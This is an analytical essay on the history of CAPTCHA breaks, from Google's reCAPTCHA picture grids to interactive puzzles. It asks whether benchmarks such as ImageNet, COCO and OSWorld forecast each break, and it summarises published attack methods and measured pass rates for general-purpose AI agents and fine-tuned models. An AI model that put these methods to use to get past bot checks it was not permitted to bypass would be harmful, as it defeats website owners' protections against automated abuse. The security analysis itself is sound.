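Google began replacing distorted text with a checkbox marked "I'm not a robot" on 3 December 2014, a year after its researchers had shown that a neural network could read the hardest examples. Shet (2014), in *Are you a robot?*, cited the network's 99.8% accuracy as the reason and said that distorted text alone was no longer a dependable test. Google's Advanced Risk Analysis system judged visitors by their behaviour before, during and after the click. If it was confident that a visitor was human, the click was enough. In the week before the announcement, more than 60% of WordPress's reCAPTCHA traffic and more than 80% of that at the online shop Humble Bundle passed with only a click.

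Other visitors still had to solve a challenge. In a new type, they saw nine small pictures and tapped those that matched a clue. Shet wrote that tapping photographs of cats or turkeys on a phone was much easier than typing distorted text, and described the task as a classic computer-vision problem. Shet did not claim in the announcement that the task was difficult for programs.

### What ImageNet showed by 2014

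Researchers already had a large public benchmark for naming the object in a photograph. The ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010, gave competitors about 1.2 million labelled pictures in 1,000 categories to train programs that would label new pictures. Each test picture had one official label, even if it showed several objects, so a program could offer five guesses. A program's top-5 error is the share of test pictures for which none of its five guesses matched the label.

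*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives winning error rates of 28.2% for 2010, 16.4% for 2012 and 6.7% for 2014. The table adds widely cited figures for the other years. The last column shows how often a program would get nine pictures in a row right at each year's accuracy.

| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Nine pictures right |
|---|---|---|---|
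| 2010 | NEC | 28.2% | 5% |
| 2011 | Xerox | 25.8% | 7% |
| 2012 | SuperVision, the first deep convolutional network to win | 16.4% | 20% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 33% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% | 54% |
| 2015 | Microsoft | 3.6% | 72% |

Top-5 error converts only roughly to performance on a grid, because it does not count wrong guesses made alongside the right one, and in a grid a wrong guess could lead the program to select a picture that doesn't match. But a grid is also easier, because the clue names the object and the program only has to decide whether each picture shows it. At a 1% tolerance, a program has to solve one grid in a hundred, which takes about 60% accuracy on each of nine pictures (0.01^(1/9)). The winner of the first contest was already above that.

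Google knew these results well, since GoogLeNet was its own entry. Szegedy (2014) announced the win in *Building a deeper understanding of images* on 5 September, three months before the grids appeared. The team included Pierre Sermanet, who had won the cats-and-dogs contest on Asirra's photographs earlier that year. Google's own researchers had therefore helped bring the component task within reach before the company introduced the grids.

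Many accounts of ImageNet compare these scores with a human error rate of 5.1%, which programs beat in 2015. Russakovsky and colleagues measured that rate from one expert annotator, who practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 others, at about a minute each. The annotator had a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures of each category. GoogLeNet got 6.8% of the same pictures wrong. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 pictures, had an error rate of 12.0% on a smaller test.

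The human estimate has little bearing on the grids. About 37% of the first annotator's mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as dog breeds, and another 24% came from not realising that the right category was on the list. Picking out the dogs in a grid doesn't require telling 120 breeds apart. As with speech recognition, breaking the test was much easier than matching people.

### The first break

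Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis published the first thorough attack on the grids in *I Am Robot* (2016). The attack was public knowledge by April of that year, when readers were commenting on Schneier on Security's post *Breaking Semantic Image CAPTCHAs*.

The researchers, at Columbia University, used online services that return descriptive tags for a picture, and compared the tags with the clue. Their program passed 70.78% of 2,235 live challenges, taking about 19 seconds for each. They chose Clarifai, a service from the winner of the 2013 ImageNet contest. In an earlier trial on 700 saved challenges, the program using Clarifai's tags picked exactly the right pictures 40.2% of the time. That is close to the 33% in the table, though the agreement may be partly luck, because the program also had other information, including how many pictures to select.

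The program could also pass 41.57% of challenges without a paid service, using Caffe, a free software library that could run on an ordinary computer. Caffe's main author, Yangqing Jia, was another member of Google's winning ImageNet team. When Sivakorn and colleagues sent their 700 saved challenges to a company that employs people to solve CAPTCHAs, its workers passed only 321 of them. The program's approach also passed 83.5% of 200 challenges from a similar test on Facebook, which used larger and more varied pictures.

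Google reused pictures, so the researchers' program could recognise some from a collection of 3,000 that they had labelled by hand. Without that collection, the pass rate in trials was 66.57%, so the reuse probably added only a few percentage points.

The marking rules were a bigger weakness. In 74% of the challenges that Sivakorn and colleagues checked, two of the nine pictures were correct, and reCAPTCHA accepted one wrong choice in addition to the correct ones. A program that picked three pictures at random would therefore pass a two-answer challenge once in 12 attempts on average. Since nearly all the other challenges had three correct answers, it would pass about 6.5% of challenges overall. If Google used the same rules when it launched the grid in December 2014, random guessing would have exceeded a 1% tolerance from the start, without any computer vision.

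Google probably did not expect such a test to keep programs out by itself, since Shet's announcement presented it as a way to gather more evidence about visitors whom the risk analysis could not classify. The ImageNet scores would have been a good warning for a website that relied on the pictures alone. By 2010 they had passed the needed accuracy, about six years before the published break and four years before the grids existed.

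### Pictures cut into squares

Google changed the grids and the risk analysis after Sivakorn and colleagues reported their findings. The newer challenges used ordinary street scenes instead of plates of sushi, and many divided a single photograph into sixteen squares. The visitor had to select every square that contained part of an object such as a bus.

This task requires more than naming the main object in a picture. A bus may extend across six squares, one of which shows only a corner of its roof, and another square may contain a crosswalk, a car and a traffic light. *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, by Imran Hossen and colleagues, tested how far the change had weakened the older attacks. Four tagging services each passed between 19% and 47% of 100 live challenges, with Clarifai at 27%. A classifier trained on more than 98,000 pictures passed 21%.

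Russakovsky and colleagues had described similar weaknesses in 2014. They attributed about 21% of GoogLeNet's errors to small or thin objects and 13% to photographs with altered colours or contrast, which caused people almost no trouble. A designer looking for harder pictures could have started from that list. Still, even the weakest of the old methods passed nearly 20% of challenges, far above a 1% tolerance.

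The relevant benchmark for the new grids was object detection, in which a program draws a box around each object and names it. Scorers compare a predicted box with the true one by dividing the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. If a program draws a 20-by-20-pixel box around a 10-by-10 object, the score is 100/400, or 25%, which is below the usual 50% threshold, so the detection fails. Researchers then calculate average precision for each category, as in the PASCAL contest, and average the results over all categories.

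On ImageNet's detection task, the winning score rose from 22.6% in 2013 to 43.9% in 2014. Some of that rise came from extra training data, which alone raised the 2013 winner's system to 26.3%. From 2015 the main contest used COCO, a collection of more than 328,000 photographs of everyday scenes. COCO's main score also rewards boxes that fit more tightly than the 50% rule requires. The winning entry scored about 37% in 2015 and about 52% in 2017, and by 2023 the best published systems had reached about 66%.

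COCO was an unusually close match for a CAPTCHA, because eight of its categories, including buses, cars, traffic lights and fire hydrants, appeared frequently in Google's grids. Hossen and colleagues trained one detector on COCO and another on their own pictures of objects missing from COCO, such as crosswalks and chimneys. Both used YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), a family of detectors designed for speed. The detectors drew boxes around objects, and a simple program selected the squares that each box touched.

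In the main test, they submitted 800 challenges to four websites. The checkbox was enough in 12 cases, and the program passed 656 of the other 788, or 83.25%. It passed 71.26% of 87 challenges in which new pictures replaced those already clicked.

Under the 50% rule, the COCO detector's average precision was only 57.4%, and the other detector's was 51.8%. The program still passed five challenges out of six. Selecting the right squares does not require a tight box, and Google used only 19 kinds of object, five of which made up over three-quarters of the challenges. Average precision cannot be used in the t^(1/n) formula, so a defender could not have calculated from COCO exactly when the grids would fail. But the 2015 COCO winner had already scored about 59% under the same rule, which suggests that Google had moved its test to another task that was within reach.

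Ready-made detection services did much worse, passing 31% to 38% of challenges. As with eBay's audio digits, testing the CAPTCHA against commercial products would have made it look stronger than it was. Google also added noise to some pictures. On 52 very noisy ones, the original detectors found fewer than 60% of the objects, but retraining them on artificially degraded photographs raised this to more than 73%.

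### What "100%" counted

The grids' failure became international news when Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024) reported in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* that their program solved 100% of Google's CAPTCHAs, compared with 68 to 71% in earlier work. They had adapted a newer version of YOLO using about 14,000 labelled pictures. The earlier figures came from Sivakorn and colleagues and from *Using Deep Learning to Solve Google reCAPTCHA v2's Image Challenges* (2020). Plesner and colleagues left Hossen and colleagues' 83.25% out of the comparison, although they cited the paper.

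The old and new percentages measure different things. Sivakorn and colleagues counted the challenges their program passed, while Plesner and colleagues counted runs, each of which continued until reCAPTCHA let the program in. One successful run took 91 challenges. The median run took between 2 and 13, depending on what Google could tell about the visitor. Most conditions were tested with 50 to 100 runs. Under one condition the program got stuck on its 21st run and the researchers gave up after about 200 challenges, so the success rate was not always 100% even when counted by runs.

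Repetition turns a moderate success rate into a near-certain one. If a program passes each challenge with probability p, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At the 70.78% success rate that Sivakorn and colleagues reported, the chance of passing is 97.5% within three attempts and 99.8% within five. The 2016 program would therefore also have scored close to 100% on the 2024 measure if Google had let it keep trying.

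The same arithmetic explains why the recogniser could succeed despite being fairly inaccurate. Its first guess was right for 82.4% of pictures, and the news site NoypiGeeks gave a range of 69% to 100% depending on the object. At 69% per picture, a program gets all nine right only 3.5% of the time, but has an even chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. The real odds are better, because most mistakes on pictures without the target object don't change the answer. If the clue is "bus", a program that confuses a bridge with a chimney still correctly selects neither. A program can also skip kinds of object it handles badly, and this one skipped four kinds on the grids made from a single photograph.

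Plesner and colleagues also compared their program with a person working under the same conditions. The program needed an average of 2.71 challenges per run and the person 3.50, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Google mostly gave the person grids with replacement pictures and mostly gave the program the other kinds, so the comparison doesn't show that either was better at recognising objects.

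Press reports left out most of this detail. The Decoder's *Google's reCAPTCHA is no match for new AI system* said that reCAPTCHA could be "completely bypassed". Sims, in *AI bots can now solve those pesky traffic light Captchas*, wrote that software could now get past Google's version entirely. The headline of PetaPixel's *Scientists Made an AI Model That Beats CAPTCHAs Every Single Time* (2024) is accurate only if "every time" allows for dozens of attempts. The researchers had encouraged such readings by declaring that the world was "officially in the age beyond captchas". In 2026, United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* still reported that the system was 100% accurate and outperformed humans.

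The grids were vulnerable well before 2024, although those reports would have made their failure seem sudden. Published attacks had passed about 71% of challenges in 2016 and 83% in 2020, both far above a 1% tolerance. The 2024 paper added evidence that a program could pass repeatedly without Google blocking it, and its public code made the attack easier to reproduce.

Detectors can still miss objects in Google's pictures. A Princeton thesis, *Evaluating Google's reCAPTCHA v2 Security Through Single-Category Object Detection* (2026), describes a detector trained only to find cars and tested on 1,132 of Google's challenge pictures. When it reported a car it was right 96.8% of the time, but it found only 57.0% of the cars. The thesis concludes that the grids offer real, though not absolute, security, because a program has to find every car to pass. If a grid has three squares with cars and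 the detector has a 57% chance of finding each, it finds all three about 19% of the time. That rate is more than enough for an attacker who can retry. The detector was not tested on live challenges, so its actual pass rate is unknown.

### Judging the visitor

The right answer does not guarantee entry. When Hossen and colleagues controlled the browser with a different automation tool, their success rate fell from 83.25% to 32%, although the detectors were the same. Google rejected many answers that seemed correct, blocked some requests outright and served more of the harder challenges. Roughly speaking,

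chance of getting in = chance of a right answer × chance that Google accepts the visitor

and ImageNet and COCO bear only on the first factor.

Cookies and browser history have a large effect on how many challenges a visitor must solve. Cookies are small files through which a website recognises a returning browser. With data from a real person's browser, the program that Plesner and colleagues built needed an average of 2.71 challenges per run, compared with 8.38 without it. Google apparently treated the visitor as someone it knew, since neither the pictures nor the recogniser had changed. A person who clears cookies or uses a new computer can therefore look more suspicious than a program using someone else's browser history.

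The risk analysis also had serious flaws. In their 2016 study, Sivakorn and colleagues found that an old enough Google tracking cookie could pass the checkbox, even with no browsing history. Their system collected more than 52,000 such passes a day from a single network address. The break involved no image recognition, so nobody could have predicted it from recognition scores. Google changed its risk analysis after the researchers reported the flaw, but no such change could undo the progress on ImageNet.

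In October 2018 Google released reCAPTCHA v3, which sets no challenge. It calculates a risk score from how a visitor uses the site, and each website decides which scores to block. This spares honest visitors a nuisance, but those with little history may fail without knowing why. Plesner and colleagues note that websites often send such people to the older version with picture grids.

No public benchmark tracks this part of the defence, and one would be hard to build. Google keeps its signals secret and can change them at any time, and realistic test data would consist of people's private browsing records. A fixed dataset would soon be out of date, because attackers adapt to whatever Google checks. Researchers can test the live service from outside, as all three teams did, but each result describes only one set of browsers and network addresses in one period. As recognition approaches perfection,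 nearly all of the remaining protection comes from these signals, which nobody outside Google can track over time.

Google's picture grids are still in use in 2026, but there is no reliable count of the websites that display them. In September 2024 PetaPixel, citing Ars Technica, reported that millions of websites still used reCAPTCHA v2, the version with the grids, and that v3 fell back on it for suspected bots. According to United Nations University, many sites stay with reCAPTCHA by default, even after changes to its terms and pricing. The number of v2 installations is a poor measure of how often people see a grid, because many visitors to v2 sites pass at the checkbox and some visitors to v3 sites are sent to a grid.

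## General-purpose AI agents and interactive puzzle CAPTCHAs

In some CAPTCHAs, visitors solve an interactive puzzle instead of labelling photographs. In a slide puzzle, the visitor drags a missing piece into its hole. In others, the visitor rotates an object until it faces the right way, adds up the spots on several dice or clicks a set of icons in a given order. Companies such as GeeTest, hCaptcha and Arkose Labs sell such puzzles to websites.

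Designers expected interactive puzzles to outlast recognition tests because a program has to do more than name the objects. It also has to understand the instructions, act at the right point on the screen, notice how the picture has changed and decide when it has finished. In *Open CaptchaWorld*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) left distorted text and static image classification out of their test set because simple programs could already solve both. They chose dragging, aligning, counting and ordered clicking, which people find easy but which were hard for AI agents, meaning general-purpose AI models that look at screenshots and control a mouse and keyboard.

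### Few steps and few possible answers

The formula for needed accuracy shows a weakness in that reasoning. Luo and colleagues asked people to count the separate acts of seeing, deciding and moving that each puzzle required, which averaged 2.94. If the defender tolerates a 1% pass rate, a program that must get three steps right needs only about 22% accuracy on each (0.01^(1/3)), compared with 68% on each photograph in Microsoft's cats-and-dogs test. An interactive puzzle with so few steps is therefore secure only if programs nearly always fail at one of them.

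Many of the puzzles also have few possible answers. For *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 50,000 puzzles of the twenty types that Luo and colleagues had chosen. In seven types, the visitor uses arrows to move through five to eight candidate pictures and submits the one that matches, so a random choice succeeds 12.5% to 20% of the time. In another type, the visitor clicks the largest region of a picture. That region covers 38.8% of the picture on average, so a random click succeeds about that often. Three commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, scored between 36.0% and 37.5% on this type, no better than chance, while people scored 97.5%.

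Blind guessing would succeed more than 1% of the time on at least eleven of the twenty puzzle types. A website can lower that rate by asking for several puzzles in a row. Three puzzles with five options each bring it down to 0.8%, but honest visitors then have to solve all three.

### The puzzles as benchmarks

For the earlier CAPTCHA families, a forecaster had to find a benchmark that resembled the test. But researchers have turned interactive puzzles themselves into benchmarks, so a forecaster can read agents' scores directly. Besides the two sets already described, *CaptchaMind* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced CaptchaBench, which has eight types of puzzle, and *HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) introduced a set with ten. The table gives the best score by a general-purpose model with no special training. A dash means the main results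 include no human score.

| Published | Test set | Best model | Score | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Open CaptchaWorld | OpenAI o3 | 40.0% | 93.3% |
| May 2026 | CaptchaBench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 47.4% | – |
| June 2026 | HLL, uncluttered pages | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | – |
| September 2026 | CaptchaArena | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.2% | 94.1% |

Another set, Halligan, appeared at the USENIX Security conference in 2025 and has 2,600 puzzles of 26 types taken from real websites. Its creators also built a solver, likewise called Halligan, which uses a general-purpose model and treats each puzzle as a search for the best answer. When Wang and colleagues ran an adapted version of the solver on CaptchaBench, it scored 54.7%, about seven percentage points more than the best model working alone.

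The scores do not form a trend, because the puzzle sets differ too much. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 51.0% of the dice-addition puzzles in CaptchaBench but 7.5% of those in CaptchaArena. On puzzles that ask which icons a line connects, it scored 7.5% in CaptchaBench and 60.5% in CaptchaArena. The choice of models matters too. Zhang and colleagues did not test Claude Opus 4.6, which scored highest on HLL, and Claude Sonnet 4 was sixteen months old when their paper appeared.

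The 2025 figure is also imprecise. Luo and colleagues showed each agent every type of puzzle once, and nearly all the agents' scores are multiples of 5%, so o3's 40.0% probably means it solved eight of twenty puzzles. With so few attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 64%.

### What HLL measured

Song and colleagues tested eight models on HLL. They started with plain web pages, then surrounded the puzzles with other content and misleading buttons. They also made five puzzle types harder, for instance by requiring a slider to stop closer to its target. For eight types, they also ran a test that counted a right answer only if the recorded actions looked like a plausible way of reaching it. Their program checked, for example, that a dragged piece had moved continuously and that the agent had not kept repeating the same wrong choice.

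| Model | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder versions | Eight types, answer only | Eight types, actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Reading a distorted code was the easiest task, and the five leading models each got at least 97.75% right. The hardest was clicking icons in order, on which the eight models averaged 21% and even Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 55.5%. Restoring a scrambled picture by swapping its tiles was the second hardest, with an average of 25%, although Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.5%. Both tasks require an agent to keep track of what it has already done.

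The harder versions reduced scores sharply, with Gemini 3.1 Pro falling from 92.25% to zero on slider alignment. But without human scores for the same versions, it is unclear whether they would make good CAPTCHAs, because a tolerance tight enough to stop a program may also stop human visitors. The effect of clutter is less certain. GPT-5.4 improved from 68.5% to 100% on slider alignment when the page was more cluttered, which suggests that something else also affected the results.

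Checking the actions had the largest effect and changed the models' ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to third because it usually found the right answer, but often through a sequence of actions that the rules didn't allow.

Newer models recovered much of the loss. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026), an October paper by some of the same researchers, tested nine types of HLL puzzle with the actions checked. With MobileAgent, an existing program that lets a model operate a screen, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1% and GPT-5.5 passed 66.7%. OpenAI released the two models about a month apart, in March and April 2026. Claude Opus improved from 38.9% in version 4.6 to 61.1% in version 4.8. These comparisons are more informative than those between test sets because the puzzles and software were the same.

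The software controlling the model also made a large difference, so every score on these puzzles reflects both the model and its software. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 15.6% and 76.7% depending on which of four programs controlled it. With the researchers' own software, GPT-5.5 reached 80.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75.6%.

### From 11.4% to 70.5%

Training can change the result even more than software. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-9B, a freely available model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on the 4,000 test puzzles in CaptchaArena. It solved 11.4% of them as released and 70.5% after being trained on worked solutions to 12,000 other puzzles, 600 of each type. A further round of training, which rewarded the model for solving puzzles, added only 1.2 points.

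The 59-point rise is an example of an elicitation gap, the difference between what a model scores as released and what it scores after being trained or given tools for the task. The untrained model failed mainly because it submitted an answer in only 20.5% of its attempts. It averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically, but never scored above 0.5% on the other sixteen, which require the visitor to press a submit button. After training on the worked solutions, it submitted an answer in 96.8% of its attempts.

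The model probably had part of the ability before training. Zhang and colleagues left the part that processes images unchanged, so the model worked from the same visual information after training as before. But its scores on other researchers' puzzles show that it learned more than how to press a button.

| Test set | As released | After worked solutions | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaptchaArena | 11.4% | 70.5% | 71.7% |
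| Open CaptchaWorld, same types but different pictures | 9.8% | 47.2% | 51.0% |
| Halligan, types absent from the training | 0.9% | 13.6% | 20.0% |

Training on worked solutions raised the model's score by 59 points on puzzles made the same way as its training examples, by 37 on puzzles of the same types made by someone else, and by 13 on unfamiliar types. Much of the gain therefore came from practice at particular puzzles. Some of it may also have come from familiar pictures, since six of CaptchaArena's puzzle types use the same source images in training and testing, though in different puzzles. A program trained only on one website's puzzles would still suit an attacker who wants to get into that website.

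Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with a 7-billion-parameter model. It scored 68.1% on CaptchaBench after training on worked solutions. A second stage of training, which rewarded it for finding the right parts of the picture as well as for finishing, raised its score to 82.9%. No commercial model without this training scored above 47.4%.

### Forecasts from untrained scores

A defender who had tested CaptchaArena's puzzles with the untrained model would have concluded that sixteen of the twenty types were safe at a 1% tolerance. After training, the same model broke all twenty, with a lowest score of 5.7% on the dice puzzles. On Halligan's puzzles, which come from real websites, the untrained model averaged 0.9%, just under the limit. The trained model averaged 20.0% and passed at least 1% of the puzzles in 24 of the 26 types.

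eBay's audio CAPTCHA had given a similar false reassurance in 2009, when standard speech recognition hardly ever passed it but a purpose-built classifier usually did. The new case differs in that one trained model handled twenty kinds of puzzle, so attackers may no longer need a separate program for each.

Extrapolating from untrained scores would have been no better. Versions of Qwen3.5 with 27 billion and 35 billion parameters scored 11.6% and 11.4%, almost the same as the smaller one. All three submitted answers in only about 20% of attempts, so any improvement in perception or reasoning would not have shown in their scores. A forecaster plotting score against size would therefore have predicted that larger models would not help.

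A forecaster also cannot correct for the problem by adding 59 points to every untrained score. GPT-5.4 submitted an answer in 99.9% of its attempts, so it had no such procedural failure. Adding 59 points to Gemini 3.5 Flash's 69.2% would give an impossible 128%. The size of the gap depends on why a model fails, which a forecaster can learn only by examining individual attempts or training the model.

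Even poor results after training may only mean that the training was inadequate. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier researchers who trained models on CAPTCHA puzzles got poor results and had too few examples. Wang and colleagues overcame that shortage by writing a program that generated 16,000 puzzles.

The gap also changes how the 2025 results look. In Open CaptchaWorld, all nine models that Luo and colleagues tested failed on nine of the twenty puzzle types. The models controlled the browser through a program called Browser Use, which often acts on elements of the web page instead of points on the screen. Zhang and colleagues point out that it cannot perform some of the precise movements that CAPTCHAs require. When they let Claude Sonnet 4 click and drag at exact points, it solved at least 7.5% of the puzzles of every type. Anthropic had released that model in May 2025, the month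 Open CaptchaWorld appeared. The two tests used different pictures, and Luo and colleagues made too few attempts to rule out low success rates, but some of the apparent progress since 2025 probably reflects better testing instead of better models.

### Warning from general computer use

Researchers were also measuring how well agents used computers in general. OSWorld, a benchmark released in April 2024, has 369 tasks in real software, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a setting. At first, the best agent completed about 12% of them, compared with about 72% for people. OpenAI reported 38% for one of its agents in January 2025, and about 75% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026 on a corrected version.

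The first OSWorld score, available more than a year before Open CaptchaWorld, would have given far too high an estimate of how often agents could solve puzzles of two or three steps. If an OSWorld task takes ten actions and each must succeed, an agent that completes 12% of tasks gets each action right about 81% of the time (0.12^(1/10)). It would then pass a three-step puzzle about 53% of the time. In 2025, GPT-4o, a newer model than those in the first OSWorld tests, solved only 5.7% of Open CaptchaWorld's puzzles, which is close to what guessing could achieve on the easier types. Accuracy on the steps of a task like editing a spreadsheet does not carry over, because that task does not involve judging angles or counting dice.

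Later OSWorld scores also overstated how close agents were to people at solving CAPTCHAs. GPT-5.4 had slightly exceeded the human score on OSWorld, but it solved 49.4% of CaptchaArena's puzzles, compared with 94.1% for people. People do poorly on OSWorld partly because they don't know the software, whereas almost anyone can slide a puzzle piece into place.

Training models for general computer use seems to help them get as far as submitting an answer. Zhang and colleagues tested six open models that other developers had trained to operate screens, each about the size of their own model. These submitted answers in 56% to 83% of attempts, far more often than the untrained Qwen model, but solved only 19% to 35% of the puzzles. Wang and colleagues got worse results on CaptchaBench, where most of the screen-operating models they tried could not produce valid answers and the only one that ran reliably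 scored 6.5%.

Other web benchmarks excluded the most direct evidence. Online-Mind2Web leaves out websites protected by CAPTCHAs, and VisualWebArena runs on its own copies of sites. This was reasonable for measuring other skills, but agents could improve on web tasks for years without anyone recording how they did when a CAPTCHA appeared. OSWorld was an early sign that agents would learn to operate a page, but it fell short of a full warning because it didn't show when they would solve any particular puzzle.

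### Brittle agents, broken tests

Song and colleagues conclude from HLL that current agents "remain brittle" and are not yet reliable substitutes for people. This is true for someone who wants an agent to book a flight. An agent that passes 45% of the time is not much use to that person, because one failed CAPTCHA can stop the whole task.

A website that wants to keep programs out has to judge the same pass rates against a 1% limit. With its actions checked, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed at least 12.5% of the puzzles in each of the eight types. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each failed one type completely and passed more than 8% of each of the others. On CaptchaArena, each of the three commercial models passed at least 7.5% of every type. An agent that is too unreliable to replace a person can therefore still break every type of puzzle in the set.

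The best objection to this comparison is that a 1% tolerance assumes failed attempts cost almost nothing, but in 2025 they were expensive. Luo and colleagues report that a full run with o3 cost $66.40. If a run was twenty puzzles and o3 solved eight, each solution cost $8.30, far more than human solving services charge. At the same price per attempt, an agent with a 1% success rate would have cost about $332 per solution. Against such an attacker, a much looser tolerance than 1% would have been safe. Small trained models weaken the objection, because their owners can run them on their own machines without paying a commercial provider for each attempt.

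A website could also repeat the puzzles that programs fail most often, but not all of these suit people. The best score on CaptchaArena's dice puzzle was 22.5%. Requiring three in a row would reduce that to 1.1%, but people, who solve 83% of single puzzles, would pass only 57% of the time and take about a minute and a half. The slide puzzle is more promising. The trained model solved 43.9%, so it would pass six in a row 0.7% of the time, while people would pass 97% of the time in just under a minute. That advantage may not last, since the model that Wang and colleagues trained solved 91.5% of the slide puzzles in CaptchaBench, though those puzzles were easier.

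### Correct answers that fail

Websites can also reject a correct answer because of how the visitor entered it. In their October paper, Song and colleagues examined 90 attempts by GPT-5.5 running on MobileAgent and found 13 in which the answer was right but the agent's actions failed the check. The reported success rate of 66.7% implies 30 failures, so these 13 would be nearly half of them. The agent had the right answer in about 81% of attempts, and about 82% of those were accepted.

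These attempts took place in a simulator whose rules the researchers wrote. Song and colleagues state in the HLL paper that their checks do not reproduce the full bot detection of a commercial service, which may be stricter. Zhang and colleagues also ran all their tests on their own machines. Wang and colleagues came closer to real conditions by testing their trained model on 100 screenshots of CAPTCHAs from live websites, and it solved 71.0% of them. However, screenshots cannot record mouse movements, and the study left out behavioural checks.

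The older attack on Google's picture grids provides stronger evidence from live sites. Hossen and colleagues' success rate fell by more than half when they changed only the tool that controlled the browser. The loss could be larger for interactive puzzles, which give a website more movement to examine than a grid of pictures does. But a website would have to reject 96% of Halligan's correct answers to bring even its 20.0% average success rate below 1%, and it would have to be very good at recognising human visitors to avoid rejecting their correct answers too.

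## How much warning the benchmarks gave, and why the breaks still looked sudden

A fairer test of the benchmarks applies a single rule to all six CAPTCHA families and includes the cases where the rule does badly, because for any one family it is possible to find some benchmark that seems to have predicted the break. Under the simplest such rule, a family expires once public accuracy on its component task exceeds the needed accuracy, t^(1/n), with the tolerance t fixed at a 1% pass rate.

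In the table, lead time runs from the date the rule fires to the first published break. If the rule had already fired when a test launched, the last column counts from the launch, because nobody can replace a test before it exists.

| Family | In use from | Benchmark | Rule fires | First published break | Lead time | Time a defender had |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text, separable letters | About 2000 | MNIST | By 1998 | September 2002 | 4 years | At most 2 years |
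| Distorted text, tightly crowded | 2008 | MNIST | By 1998 | December 2013 | 15 years | 5 years |
| Cats and dogs (Asirra) | May 2007 | None that fits | Not before the break | March 2008 | None | None |
| Audio digits | By 2008 | Aurora-2 | About 2003 | 2008 | 5 years | Unclear |
| Picture grids | December 2014 | ImageNet | 2010 | April 2016 | 6 years | 16 months |
| Interactive puzzles | 2010s | OSWorld | April 2024 | May 2025 | 13 months | 13 months |

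The 2003 date for Aurora-2 is approximate because accuracy improved over several years. The OSWorld date assumes that a typical task takes ten actions. A general-purpose agent passed a published set of puzzles in May 2025, but programs written for one particular puzzle may have succeeded years earlier.

In four of the six rows, the rule's condition had been met before the CAPTCHA came into use or by the time anyone tested it. The 15 years for crowded text therefore reflect the age of MNIST more than any advance notice. The rule would have been more useful for deciding whether to launch a CAPTCHA than when to retire one.

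### Warnings, false alarms and false reassurance

A warning counts as timely here if a published break followed within three years of the signal or the launch, whichever came later. EZ-Gimpy lasted two years at most and Google's picture grids lasted sixteen months, so both had a timely warning. Audio-digit CAPTCHAs probably did too, since Tam and colleagues broke them in the first formal test of their security.

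The rule gave a false alarm for tightly crowded text. MNIST scores had been above the threshold for ten years when Google closed the gaps between its letters, and the design then lasted about five more years. A defender who followed the rule would have rejected the best text design available. The alarm was less wrong for other websites, because published attacks broke more loosely crowded text at Yahoo in 2008 and at eBay in 2011.

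The benchmarks were falsely reassuring about Asirra. No public score on cats and dogs had reached the 68% an attack needed, and the PASCAL results encouraged its designers to forecast that programs would struggle to exceed 60%. Golle disproved that forecast within a year of the launch.

Interactive puzzles are harder to classify. OSWorld gave a timely warning, but it did so by overstating what agents could do. It implied that they should pass about half of all three-step puzzles when GPT-4o was passing 5.7%. Scores on the puzzles themselves understated the risk. Sixteen of CaptchaArena's twenty types looked safe against an untrained model, but all twenty failed once Zhang and colleagues had trained it.

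If puzzles count as a success, the rule was right about four of the six families. A much cruder rule, that every CAPTCHA is broken within three years of its launch, does about as well. It would have been right about EZ-Gimpy, Asirra and the picture grids, and possibly about audio. Six cases are too few to show that the benchmarks improved the predictions, and they can't give a proper rate of false alarms because all six families were eventually broken.

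### What made a signal reliable

A benchmark could give warning of a break only if it measured the ability that the CAPTCHA's designers were counting on machines not to have. For EZ-Gimpy, that ability was recognising warped letters, which is close to what MNIST measures. For crowded text, it was finding the letters, which Yan and Salah El Ahmad describe as often "a combinatorially hard problem". Further progress on recognition was no evidence that programs would soon be able to find them.

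Attackers also needed examples from the test itself. A benchmark score normally describes a program trained on material like the test material, and an attacker can get comparable training only by collecting and labelling the website's own challenges. Golle did so with 13,000 of Asirra's photographs. Training on eBay's recordings raised the pass rate on its audio CAPTCHAs from 1.0% to 75.1%. Websites can't easily prevent this, because they have to show challenges to anyone who asks. A score obtained without training on a website's own challenges is therefore likely to make its test look safer than it is.

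A CAPTCHA can also remain unbroken by software after benchmarks suggest it is vulnerable, because hiring people to solve it can cost less than developing a program. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) found that human labour had largely displaced software in the services that sell CAPTCHA solutions. Customers could buy a thousand human solutions for as little as $1, compared with about $10 in 2006. Suppose a program costs $10,000 to write and passes 30% of challenges. If workers cost 50 cents per thousand solutions, the same money buys 20 million, so the program has to make more than 65 million attempts before it costs less than the workers. A website could change its CAPTCHA long before then. The owner of one solving service told the researchers that he had tried automated solvers and that they stopped working too quickly.

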